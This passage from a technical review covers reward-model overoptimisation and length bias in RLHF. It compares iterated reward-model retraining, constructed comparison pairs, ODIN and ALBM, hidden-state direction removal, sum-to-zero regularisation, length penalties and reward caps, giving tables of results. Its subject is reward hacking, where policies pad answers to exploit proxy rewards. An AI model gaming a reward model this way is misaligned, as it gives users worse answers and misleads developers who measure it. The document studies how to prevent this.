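Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the whole cycle four times. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled them in place of people. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO on a 410-million-parameter policy. They set β at only 0.0001, so the policies moved very far.

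In the first round, the gold reward collapsed to negative values beyond a KL of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

A reward model trained only on the latest round's comparisons also prevented the collapse, even though it had no more data than the first reward model. Labels on responses like the policy's therefore seem to help even when the total number of labels stays the same. But each round only shifts the range that the labels cover. In every round, the proxy and gold score distributions diverged again at high KL, most rapidly in the first.

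Restarting each round's policy from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. When each round instead continued from the previous policy, the average gold reward did not exceed zero in the third and fourth rounds. A developer should therefore not expect a better reward model to repair a policy that has already overoptimized.

The evidence comes from actual PPO training, mostly with eight random seeds per method, but the models are small and the labels are simulated. Wolf and colleagues measured gold reward against KL, not response length. With human annotators, most of the work would be collecting 1,000 comparisons per round and retraining both models.

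### Constructing pairs that separate length from content

Having a language model write comparisons costs less than having people judge them. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to produce two kinds of variant of a response. One keeps the content and changes the length, for example by adding or removing filler. The other keeps the length and changes the content, for example by removing details.

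Kim and colleagues started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, and generated about 945,000 variants. A reward model scored each pair again each time one response had been rewritten to match the other's length. They classed a pair as length-biased if the model's preference reversed in more than half of these tests, which happened in 47% of pairs.

For each such pair, suppose A is the longer response that the reward model originally preferred to B. The new training data include a shortened A that loses to B, and a version of A with worse content that loses to A itself. Altogether, Kim and colleagues trained on 412,286 comparisons. They tested the result with PPO on a 3-billion-parameter model and measured win rates against Llama 2 7B chat:

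| Policy | Average length | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised model | 2,061 | 25.7% | 17.0% |
| PPO, uncorrected reward model | 2,048 | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| PPO, reward model with constructed pairs | 1,118 | 32.6% | 37.2% |

The improvement is large, but its cause is uncertain. The corrected reward model also received hundreds of thousands of extra training examples about content, which could have raised the win rate without any change in length bias. On pairs where people preferred a much shorter response, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, which is about chance. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, was also near chance, at 51%. Training with LoRA, which takes less compute because it adjusts only a small set of added weights, left accuracy on the shorter-response pairs at 25%.

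The uncorrected reward model did not lengthen responses in this experiment, so the results don't show whether the method would stop a policy from leaving the annotated range. The constructed pairs also add little evidence about longer responses, because Kim and colleagues took their length categories from the existing data and matched each rewritten response to the length of an existing one. They labelled each rewritten pair using the reward model's own preference at matched length, not a new human judgement.

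An earlier method, *RRM*, constructs pairs from existing responses, including some written for other prompts. It labels a response written for the prompt as better than one written for another prompt, and labels two responses written for other prompts as a tie. The borrowed responses vary in length and format regardless of the prompt, so those features predict the winner less reliably.

These pairs can fill a gap inside the pooled range. In the earlier example, factual questions had answers of about 50 tokens and requests for explanation had answers of about 150, and no pair compared the two lengths. RRM would add ties between 50-token and 150-token responses to the same factual question. However, the tied responses are off-topic, so the network still has to generalize to relevant ones. The borrowed responses are also no longer than the longest response already in the data.

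RRM expanded 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million training examples, after discarding many that the original reward model judged correctly. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. In best-of-64 sampling, average response length fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770. With DPO, average length fell from 2,416 to 1,723, and the win rate adjusted for length rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. The paper reports no test with PPO or another online method.

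RRM doesn't require the developer to know which feature is biased. In a separate test, the team added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses. Best-of-n selection was then less likely to favour responses that began with the phrase when it used RRM than when it used an ordinary reward model.

A developer can also construct pairs beyond the annotated range, although neither paper tests this. The padded answers from a length sweep would serve the purpose. If annotators confirm on a sample that the padding adds nothing, the developer can label each padded answer as a tie with its original. With d as the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

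```
loss = − ½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)
```

which is lowest when d is zero. If the developer instead always marks the shorter answer as the winner, the reward model may learn that long answers are bad. The data should also include long answers with useful extra content, so that the reward model has some reason to distinguish detail from padding.

### Giving length a separate score

Other methods keep the same comparisons but change how the reward model uses them. ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the reward model two outputs. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then trains the policy on only the second output.

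Like FiMi-RM, this method removes a correlation only within the training batches. For example, a score that falls as responses lengthen from 50 to 100 tokens, then rises by the same amount from 100 to 150, can have no correlation with length. If the rise continued past 150 tokens, the network would still overrate a 600-token response.

Removing the correlation everywhere can also discard a legitimate preference for detail. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tested several corrections on WebGPT with a 7-billion-parameter model. Their own method, ALBM, keeps ODIN's two scores and adds a third output, which reads the prompt and sets a weight for the length score:

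```
reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score
```

Bu and colleagues divided the test pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. They call one group length-sensitive and the other length-neutral:

| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Errors, length-sensitive | Errors, length-neutral | Average length after PPO | Wins and losses against uncorrected policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
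| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19% | 64% | 261 | – |
| Comparisons balanced by length | 59.1% | 44% | 37% | 125 | 25%, 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45% | 39% | 206 | 28%, 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30% | 47% | 228 | 37%, 28% |

The supervised model averaged 198, so the uncorrected reward model did lengthen responses here, and ODIN removed most of the growth. The trade-off between the two groups partly results from how Bu and colleagues defined them, since any reward model that relies less on length will make more errors where the longer response won. The drop in overall accuracy from 62.2% to 57.9% is better evidence that ODIN removed something useful.

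ALBM avoids that drop, but it may be less effective at limiting extrapolation. On a prompt with a high weight, the reward again rises with the length score, and ALBM does not make that score level off at the end of the annotated range. Its policy also produced longer responses than ODIN's.

Other tests of ODIN give mixed results. *RRM* reports that, with DPO, ODIN shortened responses from 2,416 characters to 1,559 and raised the length-adjusted win rate from 33.5% to 48.3%. Kim and colleagues found that, with PPO, it halved the length but reduced the adjusted win rate to 12.2%, below the supervised model's 17.0%. All three teams were comparing ODIN with a method of their own, so they may have tuned it less carefully. ODIN adds little computation. Bu and colleagues measured only a 0.75% increase in the time ALBM takes to score a response with its additional output.

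### Removing a direction from the hidden state

*One Bias After Another* corrects a trained reward model without retraining it. The method needs pairs of texts that differ in one feature. For length, the researchers had a language model rewrite correct answers to school mathematics problems more verbosely, which raised the average from 171 words to 477. They ran both versions through the reward model and recorded the final hidden vector h for each answer. The difference between the two groups' average vectors, scaled to unit length, gives a direction p.

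To correct a score, they subtract the part of h that lies along p. If the reward model computes its score as w·h plus a constant, the corrected score is

```
corrected score = original score − (w · p) × (p · h)
```

The size of the correction depends on p·h, which measures how far the response lies in the verbose direction. Unlike a fixed penalty per token, the correction keeps growing beyond the annotated range if p·h does, even if the relation between score and length bends there. The correction fails if the network represents very long responses along another direction. A developer can reduce that risk by building the pairs at the lengths the policy now produces, for example 150 and 600 tokens, and repeating the length sweep afterwards.

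On an older reward model that strongly favoured long responses, the procedure reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Several newer models had the opposite problem and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a verbose correct one. The procedure reduced their penalty on verbosity. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across five reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

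The researchers also tested best-of-64 selection on 512 prompts, after fitting the direction on 293 others. The average absolute correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five models. They did not train a policy, and best-of-64 has a KL of only 3.2 nats, so the method remains untested under stronger optimization.

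The same approach reduced the reward models' preference for confident wording and for answers in certain positions, but it did not work well for agreement with the user. Whenever removing that direction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also had drawbacks, such as reducing agreement with correct ones. A developer therefore can't assume that every biased feature has a direction that is safe to remove.

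### Sum-to-zero regularization

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, add a general penalty that doesn't mention length. They found that Bradley-Terry training makes the sizes of the hidden vectors increasingly uneven, and they regard this as the main cause of failures on unfamiliar responses. Their loss is

```
loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · ( average score in the batch )²
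```

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Hong and colleagues write that the penalty pushes each score towards zero in proportion to its own size. The formula does something weaker. Its derivative depends on the average of the whole batch, so it is the same for every response in it. If one pair has scores of 5 and −5, that pair adds nothing to the average and the penalty leaves the gap alone. Over many random batches, the penalty mainly discourages pairs whose two scores are both high or both low.

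The method may still work for reasons the derivation does not capture. Hong and colleagues trained policies with RLOO, an online method that compares each response's score with the average for other responses to the same prompt. In a test with a gold reward model, the gold score stopped rising halfway through training under the ordinary reward model, but kept rising under the regularized one. They then used 8-billion-parameter reward models to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy:

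| Policy | Average length | Win rate adjusted for length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised model | 2,247 | 2.6% |
| RLOO, ordinary reward model | 2,180 | 8.4% |
| RLOO, regularized reward model | 1,337 | 9.0% |

Training with the regularized reward model made responses 40% shorter than the supervised model's and 39% shorter than those from ordinary training. The 7% increase in win rate mentioned in the paper's abstract is relative. The absolute increase is 0.6 percentage points, which is smaller than the standard error of about one point for each win rate on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. Responses therefore became much shorter while the adjusted win rate stayed about the same.

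Ordinary training did not lengthen responses here either, so the experiment doesn't show that the penalty stops growth beyond the annotated range. Adding the penalty takes almost no extra effort when a developer is already training a reward model, but adding it to a finished reward model requires retraining.

### A length penalty fitted inside the range

The developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and adjust its scores before the training algorithm uses them. The simplest adjustment is to subtract a fixed amount for each token, as length-regularized DPO does, but the right amount is difficult to choose.

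Suppose the reward model scores equally good responses 0.0081 higher for each additional token inside the annotated range, which ends at 150 tokens, and the developer subtracts 0.0081 per token. The corrected score is then flat up to 150 tokens. Beyond that, whether it rises or falls with length depends on the reward model's slope there, which the developer hasn't measured.

If that slope is 0.012, the corrected reward still rises by 0.0039 per token. A 600-token response then scores 1.76 more than an equally good 150-token one, so the corrected reward model still predicts that 85% of people would choose the longer response.

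If the slope is 0.005, the penalty is too large, and each further token lowers the reward by 0.0031. Suppose a question needs a 400-token answer and the reward model scores the added detail correctly. Before the correction, the 400-token answer scores 1.25 more than a 150-token one, for a predicted preference of 78%. After the correction, the longer answer scores 0.78 less, and the predicted preference is 32%. The policy would learn to leave out detail that most readers want.

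One remedy is to fit the penalty separately on each side of 150 tokens. The penalty should equal the reward model's slope in a length sweep minus the slope that human labels support, with both slopes estimated by comparing responses to the same prompt. In the best-of-64 tests of *One Bias After Another*, removing a direction worked better than an existing correction fitted to the overall relation between score and length.

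### Capping the reward

A cap replaces every score above some limit with the limit itself. In the worked example, the developer could cap the score at its value for a 150-token response, so that longer responses earn no more. The table compares this with the fixed penalty when the reward model's slope is 0.0081 inside the range and 0.012 beyond it. The cells give the optimal policy's mean length in tokens:

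| β | No correction | Penalty of 0.0081 per token | Cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 169 | 101 | 138 |
| 0.05 | 250 | 103 | 150 |
| 0.02 | 475 | 209 | 157 |

The penalty seems to work until β becomes small. At β = 0.05 only 6% of responses exceed 150 tokens, but at β = 0.02 about 90% do, because the remaining push of 0.0039 is large relative to β. A developer who tested the penalty at one β could badly misjudge its effect at another. Compared with the penalty, the cap allows responses to grow more within the annotated range but much less beyond it.

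A cap also removes the threshold in β for the reference policy that stops with probability 0.02 at each token. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then averages about 183 tokens instead of running to the length limit, even if the reward model's slope beyond 150 tokens is steep.

These calculations assume that length alone determines the score. In practice, the cap applies to the total score, and the developer has to set it separately for each prompt because scores have no common zero. If the cap is 1.0 above the average reference response, a mediocre answer can reach it with about 123 extra tokens at 0.0081 each. The cap stops further growth in the score but doesn't prevent the policy from padding answers to reach the limit. It also removes the reward for any real improvement above the limit. *One Bias After Another* similarly notes that bounded rewards limit all scores and cannot target one feature.

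The closest evidence from training is that QRPO, which caps its rewards, avoided DPO's strong length bias. But the two methods differ in other ways, so the cap may not be the reason.

### Lowering the reward where labels are scarce

The developer can reduce the reward where the training data provide little evidence, without assuming that extra length is worthless. Behaviour-supported regularization does this for tokens that are rare in the reward model's training data. For length, the developer can measure the amount of evidence more directly by counting the comparisons at each length.

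In the earlier invented table, the true preference for a response of 151 to 300 tokens could have been as low as 50%. A cautious developer would use that figure and give no credit for the extra length. Above 300 tokens, the preference could have been as low as about 15%, which corresponds to a score 1.7 below the shorter response's. As new labels narrow the margins, the reward rises wherever people do prefer longer responses. Until then, the policy loses reward for good long answers as well as bad ones.

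Another way to be cautious is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores for each response. Wolf and colleagues tried this with the reward models from successive rounds. Those models learned from responses by different policies, so they are more likely to disagree about an unusual response than models that differ only in their random seeds. The method worked much better with reward models of 160 million parameters than with 70 million, and by the fourth round it performed nearly as well as a single model trained on all the comparisons. It needs more compute with each round, because every reward model has to score every response during PPO.

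### Which correction to try first

A developer with access to annotators should start by labelling the policy's own longer responses. A few hundred comparisons against reference responses to the same prompts are enough to show whether people want the extra length, since 300 comparisons give a standard error of about three percentage points. If people do want it, the reward needs no correction at those lengths. If they don't, the developer can add the same labels to the reward model's training data, retrain it, and restart the policy from the reference model. The evidence for retraining comes from simulated labels, but it covers repeated PPO training. If retraining is too expensive, the developer can instead fit a separate penalty or cap to these labels.

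While annotators are working, a cap at the edge of the range is a reasonable temporary measure. It needs no retraining and is less sensitive than a fixed penalty to a wrong guess about the slope beyond the range. If the reward model comes from another organization and the developer can read its hidden states but not retrain it, the alternative that takes the least work is to remove the length direction and then run a new length sweep.

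It makes sense to add constructed pairs to the human labels, particularly pairs that mark a padded answer and its original as tied, at lengths the policy might reach next. Sum-to-zero regularization takes little enough compute to include in the next reward model, but its results don't justify relying on it alone. Whichever method the developer uses, the new run should start with the same length and quality checks as the old one, because a policy that no longer gains reward from length may exploit another of the reward model's biases more heavily.
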